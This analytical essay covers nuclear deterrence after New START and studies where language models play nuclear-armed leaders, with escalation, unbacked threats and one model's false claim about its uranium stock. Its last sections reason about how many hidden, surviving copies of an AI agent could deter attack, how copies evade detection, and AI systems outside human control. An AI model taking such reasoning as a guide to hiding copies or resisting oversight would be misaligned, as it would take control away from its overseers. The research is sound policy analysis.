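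Later events have also weakened the 2006 forecast for China. With the improved accuracy in the example above, an attack using 640 warheads would have only a 29 per cent chance of destroying all of China's 320 or so new silos. Better sensors also help the defender, as China's new warning system shows. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), American forces will soon be too few to meet the traditional requirement for limiting damage. Advocates of expansion base their case on the same trend, and they would have less reason to ask for more warheads if accuracy and sensors had already made Chinese weapons easy to destroy.

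Mobile missiles and submarines depend on not being found, so an enemy's sensors threaten them more than the accuracy of its missiles. An American force of 311 would have four submarines at sea, and a new way of tracking them could expose all four at once. The 100 silos would then be the main backup, which is a good reason for a small force to keep them, though Boyd would retire them.

The search for hidden weapons may be most dangerous during a conventional war. Austin Long and Brendan Green describe an opponent that is losing such a war and scatters its nuclear weapons to protect them. American commanders might mistake this for preparation to launch, or see a last chance to attack the weapons before they are hidden.

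### Two rivals and no treaty

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the two governments were not negotiating when the six months ended. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

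Without the treaty, the United States can load more warheads onto its existing missiles. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, says the Trump administration would be right to do so. Inkstick's *No, the US Doesn't Need More Nuclear Weapons* (2026) takes the opposite view. Both views are compatible with the mainstream position, which Panda (2026) summarises in *Logics of Arming*. It holds that the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons has some relationship to their numbers and types, but that nobody can know its size precisely.

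The argument for more warheads rests heavily on having to face Russia and China at once. A force meant only for punishment can manage this. Even if only 77 of the 311 weapons got through, the United States could aim 38 at each country, nearly four times the ten bombs that Bundy said would be a disaster beyond history. A planner who wants to destroy silos, however, has to add the two target lists together. At 2.5 warheads per silo, China's new silo fields alone would take 800 warheads. That is 44 per cent of the about 1,800 that the United States can deliver promptly, by the count in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

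Acton and Panda trace the disagreement to a premise in current American strategy, that a nuclear war can be won. If the premise is true, China's growth is rapidly eroding American power and the United States should build more weapons, though they think the country is badly prepared for the arms race that might follow. If the premise is false, a numerical advantage brings no benefit.

Missile defence is part of the same dispute because it is meant to stop the warheads that survive a first strike. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome. If an American strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's 620 warheads and interceptors stopped 80 per cent of the rest, about 12 would still arrive, slightly more than the ten that Glaser and Fetter gave as the lower limit for meaningful damage limitation. With 1,000 Chinese warheads, 20 would arrive.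 Boyd noticed that supporters and opponents of missile defence tend to share the assumption that losing even one city would be unacceptable. Supporters want protection from even a single missile, while opponents say no responsible leader would risk one city on the system working.

The administration may soon drop part of the case for a larger arsenal. In August 2026 NBC News reported that a Pentagon strategy review led by Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, would put less emphasis on damage limitation. Colby told a conference in Omaha that, since both America and China have nuclear weapons, neither will be able to "absolutely dominate". Dropping the damage-limitation requirement would remove the main reason to enlarge the arsenal in response to Russian or Chinese growth. The Arms Control Association goes slightly too far in arguing that no plausible reason would remain, because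 a rival's growth could also threaten the survival of American weapons.

Colby also wants more ways to use nuclear weapons on a small scale in regional wars, where American stakes are limited. A senior Pentagon official has said that an escalating regional war is a greater danger than a surprise mass attack on the United States, according to IANS's *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). If so, Forsyth and colleagues tested their force against the less likely problem, a surprise attack. Supporters of a larger arsenal reply that small nuclear threats are believable only from a country that would also win the larger war, because otherwise the opponent can answer in kind. A senior congressional aide told NBC it was hard to imagine a study more out of line with Trump's stated position.

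The Arms Control Association opposes the new regional weapons. It points out that the United States already has a low-yield submarine warhead and an adjustable-yield bomb, and it fears that more such options would make nuclear war more likely. The review could therefore end with fewer demands on the strategic force and a larger stock of small weapons, which neither Payne nor the 311-weapon proposal recommended.

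Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won. If Trump's planners took that statement literally, they would have to give up the premise that Acton and Panda found in their strategy.

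## How AI models respond to nuclear threats in simulated crises

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear states. (Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, is not the Keith Payne who defends large American forces.) Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down, and a larger arsenal did little to help.

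### Twenty-one games

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline before the 40-turn limit and involved either a test of alliance leadership or a rising power's challenge to a declining one. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns and involved a race for minerals, an expected first strike, a threat to overthrow the government or a standoff over a strategic territory.

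On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. The models chose at the same time from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
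| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

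State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and a force whose survivability Payne rated "high". State Beta had 347 warheads, a "moderate" rating and weaknesses in its command system, but a much larger army. On each turn the models received an estimate of both sides' strength and a record of what the other side had announced and done over the previous five turns. The estimate gave Alpha 57 per cent of total nuclear power, although it had nearly six times as many warheads as Beta. According to the briefings, Alpha had significant gaps in its intelligence, while Beta was highly confident about Alpha's capabilities but less so about its intentions.

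### How often threats worked

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. After actions at or above 450, the tactical threshold, they de-escalated 18 per cent of the time. An appendix instead reports four de-escalations in 28 turns at that threshold, or 14 per cent. One more de-escalation would have raised this to 18 per cent, so the figure depends on very few events.

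Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" worked about as well, with opponents de-escalating after 77 of 285 (27 per cent). They de-escalated only by attacking less hard, and no model chose any of the eight concessions in any game.

Payne concludes that the few successful threats came from models that had already carried out earlier ones, and that a strong arsenal mattered little. His main example is GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models, although it had 57 per cent of the nuclear power. Its opponents had learned that it would hold back. Under deadlines, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games.

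Payne's counts give weaker support to the idea that carrying out threats makes later ones work. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to back them up. Opponents still de-escalated after 27 per cent of its threats, compared with 29 per cent for Claude, which was more likely to carry out its threats. At 450 and above, GPT-5.2 had the best results of the three models, succeeding in two of seven turns, while the other two combined succeeded in two of 21. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's nuclear actions worked because opponents did not expect them, whereas a reputation for following through would have led opponents to expect them.

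De-escalation is also a demanding test. If Alpha threatens to retaliate for a nuclear strike and Beta continues its conventional attack, the threat may have fully deterred a nuclear strike, but Payne counts it as a failure because Beta did not de-escalate. He was mostly measuring compellence, which means getting an opponent to change course, as Moscow did when it frightened Beijing into talks in 1969. Compellence is usually thought harder than deterrence. Judging whether 25 per cent is low also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

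The widely reported figure of 95 per cent also needs care, because King's College London described it as the share of scenarios in which the models threatened nuclear strikes, while the paper describes it as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. The paper's category for tactical use covers everything from 450 upwards, including the threats at 850 and 950.

### Would more surviving weapons have helped?

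If Payne is right about possession, a state facing such an opponent could not make its force sufficient just by spending more on it. Suppose the opponent thinks the force has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and that the state has only a 5 per cent chance of using it if it survives. The opponent would then put the chance of retaliation at 4 per cent. Making survival certain would raise that only to 5 per cent, whereas persuading the opponent that the state was as likely as not to use a surviving force would raise it to 40 per cent.

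The study cannot test this, because Payne never varied the number of surviving weapons. Each side's arsenal started at the same size in every game, and combat wore it down slowly. Even an all-out exchange destroyed only about 18 per cent of a side's nuclear force per turn, or at most twice that for the weaker side. The higher loss would still have left Beta with more than 200 warheads. Beta's arsenal was also larger than the 311 weapons that Forsyth and colleagues proposed for the United States.

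A supporter of minimum deterrence would therefore expect Payne's result. If 347 warheads are far more than enough, 1,944 should add little leverage. In the games, superiority did not help GPT-5.2 when it was unwilling to fight. The games do not show whether an opponent would behave differently if it faced three surviving warheads, or none.

The game also left little room for a second strike. If both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction. If only one did, it gained territory and could win immediately. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, and both times the game ended on that turn, before Gemini could retaliate. Those two attacks therefore did not test Wohlstetter's problem of how to retaliate after being attacked.

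Citizens' deaths did not affect the score either, although the models sometimes wrote as if they mattered. GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to avoid population centres. On the last turn of the minerals game, before ordering a tactical strike, it wrote that nuclear use "could invite retaliation, but the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Ellsberg's leader reasons the same way, comparing the risk of striking with the consequences of waiting. But a model can write this sentence without treating the destruction of a fictional city as a loss, and we cannot tell from the transcripts whether GPT-5.2 treated it as one.

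### Deadlines, prompts and accidents

Payne's prompts pushed the models towards escalation. In the first-strike scenario, they read that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. If so, the side that struck first had little reason to fear a second strike. In the alliance scenario, they read that backing down would make allies defect, which may help explain why no model conceded anything.

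GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadline games also had different stakes.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed only the deadline between conditions. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for a player was attacking a passive opponent, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each condition, using four models.

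| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Two players, told there were exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two players who could exchange messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts that a known deadline encourages attack. In the last round, players have no future cooperation to protect, so each attacks. Knowing this, each has a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. This prediction makes it more likely that the deadlines themselves changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. A threat may also look weaker in a game with a known last turn than it would in a continuing rivalry.

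Accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's simulations. Once a player reached the nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally raised, never lowered, by one to three steps on the escalation ladder. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, level 1000, once. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, objects that Payne included the accidents in his totals for the models' behaviour. Payne discloses the accidents, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach 1000, a level it never chose.

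*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation for the escalation. Models are trained on published strategic writing, which has much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, and the doubts that officials express in private are missing from the training text. This explanation is plausible but untested. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, answers its title question with "We don't know".

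Panda and Reddie mainly object that such games provide data about language models, not people. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict what Moscow or Beijing would do, but the objection doesn't apply to using them to study an AI opponent.

### Later experiments

Other researchers soon tested more models with different games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 76 nuclear crises written by experts, and asked each question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

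The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the share by at most about 8 percentage points for any model. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since their doctrines differ. But a planner trying to work out what would deter a model would need to know which state it was advising.

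*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in a board game where players raced to build a bomb. Nuclear launches decided 46 of 54 matches, and no match ended in mutual destruction. Ricci warns against calling these results a failure of deterrence, because launches were secret until they landed and the victim never knew to fire back.

One match ended in a draw because of a nuclear threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb and would launch unless GLM accepted a draw. DeepSeek had only 24, but GLM, which had 11 and could not see its opponent's stock, found the claim credible and agreed. GLM's belief that DeepSeek had a usable weapon was enough, even though DeepSeek had not carried out any earlier nuclear threat. This is a single case, and DeepSeek threatened a first strike rather than retaliation.

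*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a scenario with no risk of nuclear retaliation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The prompt stated that their leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Prompted in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, but never when its side was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when its side was winning, but in none when the prompt was in Japanese. Telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

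GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, including Payne's, and its results show how little a single percentage says about a model.

| Experiment | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | No deadline | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne | Deadline | Reached 450 or above in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single crisis question | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
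| Touchent | Last move against a defenceless opponent, in English | Launched in every run |

GPT-5.2 always launched in Touchent's game when the other side could not retaliate, and never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's game, where the opponent had hundreds of warheads. We would expect this if the opponent's arsenal deterred it. But the wording could explain the difference just as well, because Payne's most extreme option was openly an attack on population centres, while Touchent's prompt described a winning move in a board game.

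Touchent's game could distinguish between the two explanations if someone gave the defenceless side one weapon certain to survive, then two, then ten, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. This wouldn't measure a deterrent effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in a level contest, because the model already held back when it faced no retaliation. But it might show how many surviving weapons it takes to stop GPT-5.2 from launching.

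## How many surviving copies would deter an AI opponent

Nobody appears to have published a threshold for how many copies of an AI agent would have to survive an attack, and be able to retaliate, to deter an opponent. Some of the closest work argues that rivals in an AI race cannot retaliate at all, and some proposes that they threaten to sabotage each other's projects beforehand. Any estimate for surviving copies is therefore an inference from the nuclear cases, and its probabilities are invented.

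The attacker's inequality applies to an AI opponent whether the agent it faces works for a government or pursues its own aims. The opponent should hold back if the chance of retaliation times the damage exceeds its expected gain.

### Counting the copies that could act

Only copies that can act after the attack count as retaliatory force. Each needs a working computer, a decision to retaliate and some way to affect what the opponent values. A stored file that nobody can run doesn't count, just as Wohlstetter didn't count bombers that couldn't take off.

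Unlike missiles, copies also share computing capacity. If an attack destroys most of that capacity, ten surviving copies that have to take turns on one machine may accomplish no more than one copy would. It therefore makes sense to count only copies with enough capacity to work at full strength. Let k be the smallest number of these that could impose a loss the opponent cares about. For some opponents k is 1, but it may be in the hundreds if the only loss the opponent cares about would take a lot of work to inflict. No number is enough if the copies cannot reach anything the opponent values.

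Suppose the opponent believes it can find and disable each copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others. By the survival formula, 29 copies would then have about a 95 per cent chance of leaving at least one survivor. If the opponent instead believes the probability is 0.99, that chance falls to about 25 per cent, and it would take 299 copies to restore it to 95 per cent, because each copy's chance of surviving has dropped from one in ten to one in a hundred.

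| Copies that must survive out of 29 (k) | Chance if the opponent finds each with probability 0.9 | Chance if it finds each with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.001% |

An opponent who could shrug off the work of one or two copies would have almost nothing to fear in the right-hand column.

A 95 per cent chance of retaliation is meant to reassure a nervous owner, and the chance needed to deter the opponent may be much lower. A 25 per cent chance is enough if the damage is more than four times the gain. Under Denis Healey's 5 per cent rule, six copies are enough even if each has a 0.99 probability of being lost, and one is enough if that probability is 0.9. For k = 1, the number of copies needed therefore ranges from one to about 300, depending on what the opponent believes and how much it stands to lose.

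This assumes that copies survive or fail separately, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model. They run the same software, so a flaw that disables one may disable them all. If the chance of such a common failure is 30 per cent, the chance that at least one copy survives cannot exceed 70 per cent. With 29 copies and a detection probability of 0.9, it is 67 per cent, and another thousand copies would add only three percentage points. A 70 per cent chance could deter most attackers, but it falls well short of assured retaliation as Wu defines it.

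Uncertainty about the opponent's abilities has a similar effect. Suppose an observer thinks the opponent's chance of finding each copy is equally likely to be 90 or 99 per cent. The chance that at least one of 29 copies survives is 95 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second, which averages to 60 per cent. Averaging the opponent's chances of finding a copy first, to 94.5 per cent, gives a survival chance of 81 per cent. This is too high because it treats the opponent's skill as if it varied from copy to copy, when an opponent that is good at finding one copy will be good at finding the others too.

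### Why two opponents may have different thresholds

The owner of the 29 copies may put the figure at 0.9 while the opponent puts it at 0.99. Both could have good reasons, since the owner knows more about its copies and the opponent knows more about its detection methods. The philosopher Simon Goldstein expects such disagreements between AI systems and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides may analyse information differently (*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, 2025). Two AI systems with similar training might reason alike, but they would still have different information.

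Goldstein uses a bargaining model from the political scientist James Fearon, in which war destroys resources, so both sides should prefer some peaceful division of the disputed prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. If the attacker believes it has a 75 per cent chance of destroying every copy and taking the whole prize, it expects 65 from war. If the defender agrees about the odds, it expects 15. These expectations add up to 80, so both sides would prefer some divisions of the 100 to fighting. But if the defender thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving and keeping the prize, it expects 85. The expectations then add up to 150, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both sides.

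The two sides could compare estimates, but each has a reason to exaggerate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this part of Fearon's theory to states racing to build advanced AI and argues that commitment problems are even more dangerous. Goldstein explains that AI capabilities may grow in sudden jumps, so a bargain that reflects today's balance of power may not reflect next month's. A deterrence threshold can become outdated in the same way. Twenty-nine copies might be enough until the opponent improves its methods of detection, and the owner might not notice the change.

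#### Unfamiliar goals

American planners argued for decades about what Soviet leaders valued, but they could assume those leaders wanted to stay alive and in power. An AI opponent might not care about losing its own copies if it expected its task to succeed without them. It might have no cities, civilians or territory to threaten. Goldstein points out that this also makes wars harder to limit, because the two sides lack the similarities that let human enemies agree to spare each other's cities or stay behind a border.

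In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that deterrence would work at all against a powerful AI outside human control. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary who notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives, and that economic sanctions, legal penalties and even force may have no effect once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

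Many familiar punishments would not hurt an AI opponent, but an AI that could plan a war could presumably also take a threat into account. Goldstein makes the standard argument that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with strange goals would still have something to lose. How much it would lose is harder to estimate. If it values computing capacity only as a means, the damage from losing some depends on how much the loss reduces its chance of achieving its goal, which an outsider may be unable to judge.

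Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. As one side becomes far stronger, its losses from fighting approach zero, and models of strategic conflict apply no better than they do to people stepping on anthills. The surviving-copies threshold likewise matters only if the survivors could still hurt the opponent.

#### Risk and time

Suppose an attacker has a 75 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 25 per cent chance of losing 200 to retaliation. The average result is a gain of 25, so an opponent that decides by the average will attack. An opponent that gives losses twice the weight of gains will count the same attack as an average loss of 25 and will not attack. Deterring these two opponents could therefore take different numbers of surviving copies, even if they agree on every probability.

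*Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about governments. Leaders who dislike risk might give up a dangerous AI project because it would probably fail, even if the expected value favoured trying. But fear of a rival's success could push them to take gambles they would normally refuse. Nobody knows which attitude to risk an AI opponent would have, and its designers may not have chosen one.

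The timing of retaliation also matters. If the opponent discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a loss ten years away counts for less than two-fifths as much as the same loss today. An opponent whose only goal is to finish a task by Friday may ignore the threat of retaliation on Saturday.

#### Losses that the opponent can restore

Unlike a destroyed city, a sabotaged AI model can often be restored from a version saved before the attack. The MIRI essay argues that sabotage would therefore delay a project without ending it. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace.

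The harm from retaliation by surviving copies also depends on how long the opponent takes to recover. If the copies disable a system worth 10 a month to the opponent, and restoring it takes three months, the opponent loses 30 plus the cost of repairs. A retaliator that believed the loss was permanent would badly overestimate its threat. The opponent may also have backups that the retaliator doesn't know about.

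#### Whether a survivor would retaliate

An opponent might expect copies to survive but doubt that they would retaliate. Retaliation doesn't bring back what the attack destroyed, and it could provoke another attack. A surviving copy also might not know whom to punish. Generous and colleagues worry that AI will make some attacks hard to trace, and an aggressor who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation.

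Extra copies do much less to offset doubt about whether survivors would retaliate if all the copies decide alike. Suppose each of the 29 copies has a 10 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 10 per cent chance of retaliating. The chance that at least one survives and retaliates is 25 per cent if the copies decide independently, but only 9.5 per cent if they all make the same decision. Identical decisions are plausible because copies of one model share their training. But the copies may not behave identically, since the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often gave different answers to the same nuclear question.

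An AI might eventually be able to prove its intentions better than a government can. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as one way for others to verify an AI's commitments. A human president cannot offer that kind of inspection. But the tools would have to show how a surviving copy would behave after an attack, and the copy might change its mind or receive new orders.

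The opponent also needs to believe that holding back will keep it safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a deterrent threat also requires credible restraint. If the opponent thinks the copies will attack it anyway, their threat gives it no reason to wait, and it may strike while it can. Kenneth Payne's simulations provide limited evidence of this danger. When two copies of Claude played each other, both had a strong record of doing what they said, but they still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

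### When secrecy helps

An opponent that doesn't know how many copies exist can't be sure that a first strike would destroy them all, which is the same uncertainty that China's hidden missiles created. But a secret force deters only an opponent that suspects it exists. If the opponent is wrongly certain that it has found every copy, the hidden ones may still retaliate, but they will not have deterred the attack.

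Whether a defender should stay silent depends on what the opponent already believes. Suppose half of all defenders have strong forces and a 95 per cent chance of retaliating, while the other half have weak forces and a 5 per cent chance. An opponent that cannot tell them apart will estimate a 50 per cent chance of retaliation from any defender, so it will be deterred only if the damage from retaliation would be more than twice its gain from attacking.

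| Damage compared with the opponent's gain | If nobody can prove strength | If strong defenders can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Attacks both | Attacks only the weak |
| 5 times | Attacks neither | Attacks only the weak |
| 25 times | Attacks neither | Attacks neither |

In the top row, the opponent doesn't believe even a strong defender's threat if its strength is secret, so a strong defender should reveal its strength if it can do so without exposing its copies. In the middle row, secrecy protects weak defenders, and the ability to prove strength is harmful because the opponent then takes silence as a sign of weakness.

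*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a formal example of the same problem. An AI learns what type of defender an attacker faces and can announce it publicly before the attacker chooses a major attack, a minor one or none. In some games the defender does worse, on average, than it would have without the AI. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to say nothing useful. Without that commitment, its silence is not credible because it has a reason to speak once it knows the defender's type.

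Claiming to have hidden copies proves little, because a defender with none would make the same claim. DeepSeek's bluff worked in Ricci's game, but a more suspicious opponent might have launched.

Public statements can also reveal too much. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that official US designation of certain AI assets as strategic could signal both their value and their vulnerability, inviting an attack. It recommends showing resolve without exposing weaknesses, which is easier for a force whose safety doesn't depend on a few secrets. A single leak could expose all 29 copies, raising the opponent's estimate from 0.9 to nearly 1 while the owner still believed it was 0.9.

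A responsible owner has another reason to limit secrecy: it must be able to find and stop its own copies. Such control could make the copies more vulnerable, as political control did with China's force, because an opponent who seized the means of stopping them could disable them all. But copies that their own government could not stop would endanger that government too.

### The argument that AI races have no second strike

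Several writers think the comparison with nuclear retaliation fails no matter how many copies survive. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. Tan finds "no credible threat of a second strike". In the model, the owner of the first AGI dominates the loser completely if the AGI works as intended, and both countries suffer equally if it escapes control.

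In the model, V is the value of AGI to the winner, π is the chance that it works as intended, D is the cost of a disaster and I is the cost of deploying it. When the winner takes everything, the leader and the follower can expect

leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country prefers to lead if V is greater than I/π, however large D is. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike destroys every enemy weapon and waiting is worth zero. In that case, a country prefers to strike first only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

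With I = 10 and π = 0.5, increasing the loss from a disaster from 100 to 1,000 raises the nuclear threshold from 120 to 1,020 but leaves the AGI threshold at 20. If AGI is worth 60 and the loss from a disaster is 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so both countries race even though they would be better off if neither deployed. The range of values where this happens, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as the disaster gets worse.

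The algebra is correct, but the contrast with nuclear weapons depends heavily on what happens to a country that waits. In Tan's AGI race, the rival deploys if a country waits, whereas waiting in the nuclear standoff preserves peace. If both countries could wait safely in the AGI race, its threshold would also be 120 when the loss from a disaster is 100. As Ellsberg explained in 1960, a nuclear leader who was sure of being attacked would compare striking first with being struck first, rather than with peace.

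Tan acknowledges part of this. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that two countries could settle into cooperation if the harm from a disaster outweighed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they modelled the choice made before a race begins, whereas in the new model the rival is already accelerating. The distinction is fair, but it means the new model is built on the assumption that deterrence has already failed to prevent the race.

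*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar dependence on expectations in a game between an AGI and the human authorities who might shut it down. The authorities choose whether to trust the AGI or strike first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AGI has no net reason to stay peaceful, conflict is the only equilibrium. If it has one, peace becomes possible, but each side's fear of the other can still lead to a fight.

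Surviving copies could change Tan's result by threatening harm to the leader alone. Suppose the follower has a 25 per cent chance of retaliating and the damage would be 200. The leader then expects to lose another 50, and the threshold for deploying AGI rises from 20 to 120. This extends Tan's model, but it resembles Tan's own remedy, a liability that falls only on the country that deploys. The retaliation must harm only the leader, because shared harm would cancel out, as the original disaster does.

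Whether such retaliation is possible depends on how completely the winner would dominate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think a country that fell behind in AI could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a second strike, and might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They suggest that a country at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Automated AI research could turn a short lead into a large one, though they leave open how likely this is.

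Hendrycks and Khoja warn in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country with sole control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, might be able to defeat nuclear deterrence altogether. If so, surviving copies of a weaker AI would probably be no safer than nuclear submarines. Any argument for a second strike in an AI race therefore depends on the two sides' AI staying fairly close in ability.

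Fear of such a gap could lead a country to hand more decisions to machines to protect its second strike, even before anyone knew the gap's size. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the countries most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation in their nuclear forces. Better analysis of sensor data might add to that worry by helping an attacker locate mobile missiles and submarines, although the attacker would have to track them in real time to disarm an opponent.

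### Deterring each other by sabotage

If retaliation after losing an AI race is hopeless, a state could act before the race is over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then military strikes on data centres, and then wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. The hope is that each government will foresee this and not make the bid.

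Minimum deterrence requires a retaliatory force that can survive an attack, whereas MAIM works only if a rival's AI project cannot survive one. The 29 copies would therefore undermine MAIM. If a saboteur has to disable every copy and finds each with probability 0.9, the chance of stopping the project is less than 5 per cent. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such an arrangement is stable only while states can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them easily. Security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival governments.

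The proposal also has trouble imposing a large enough loss on a state that makes the attempt. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and the attempt uses resources worth 10. Sabotage that merely stops the project deters the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If the saboteur also inflicts a loss of 100 elsewhere, the threshold falls to 45 per cent. This is why the MIRI essay predicts that MAIM will shift from denial towards punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI and a greater danger of war.

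Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker and forces very likely to survive. They find that MAIM fails or may fail every one. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, and it isn't obvious which one should trigger sabotage. A threat to sabotage might also provoke a counter-threat. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

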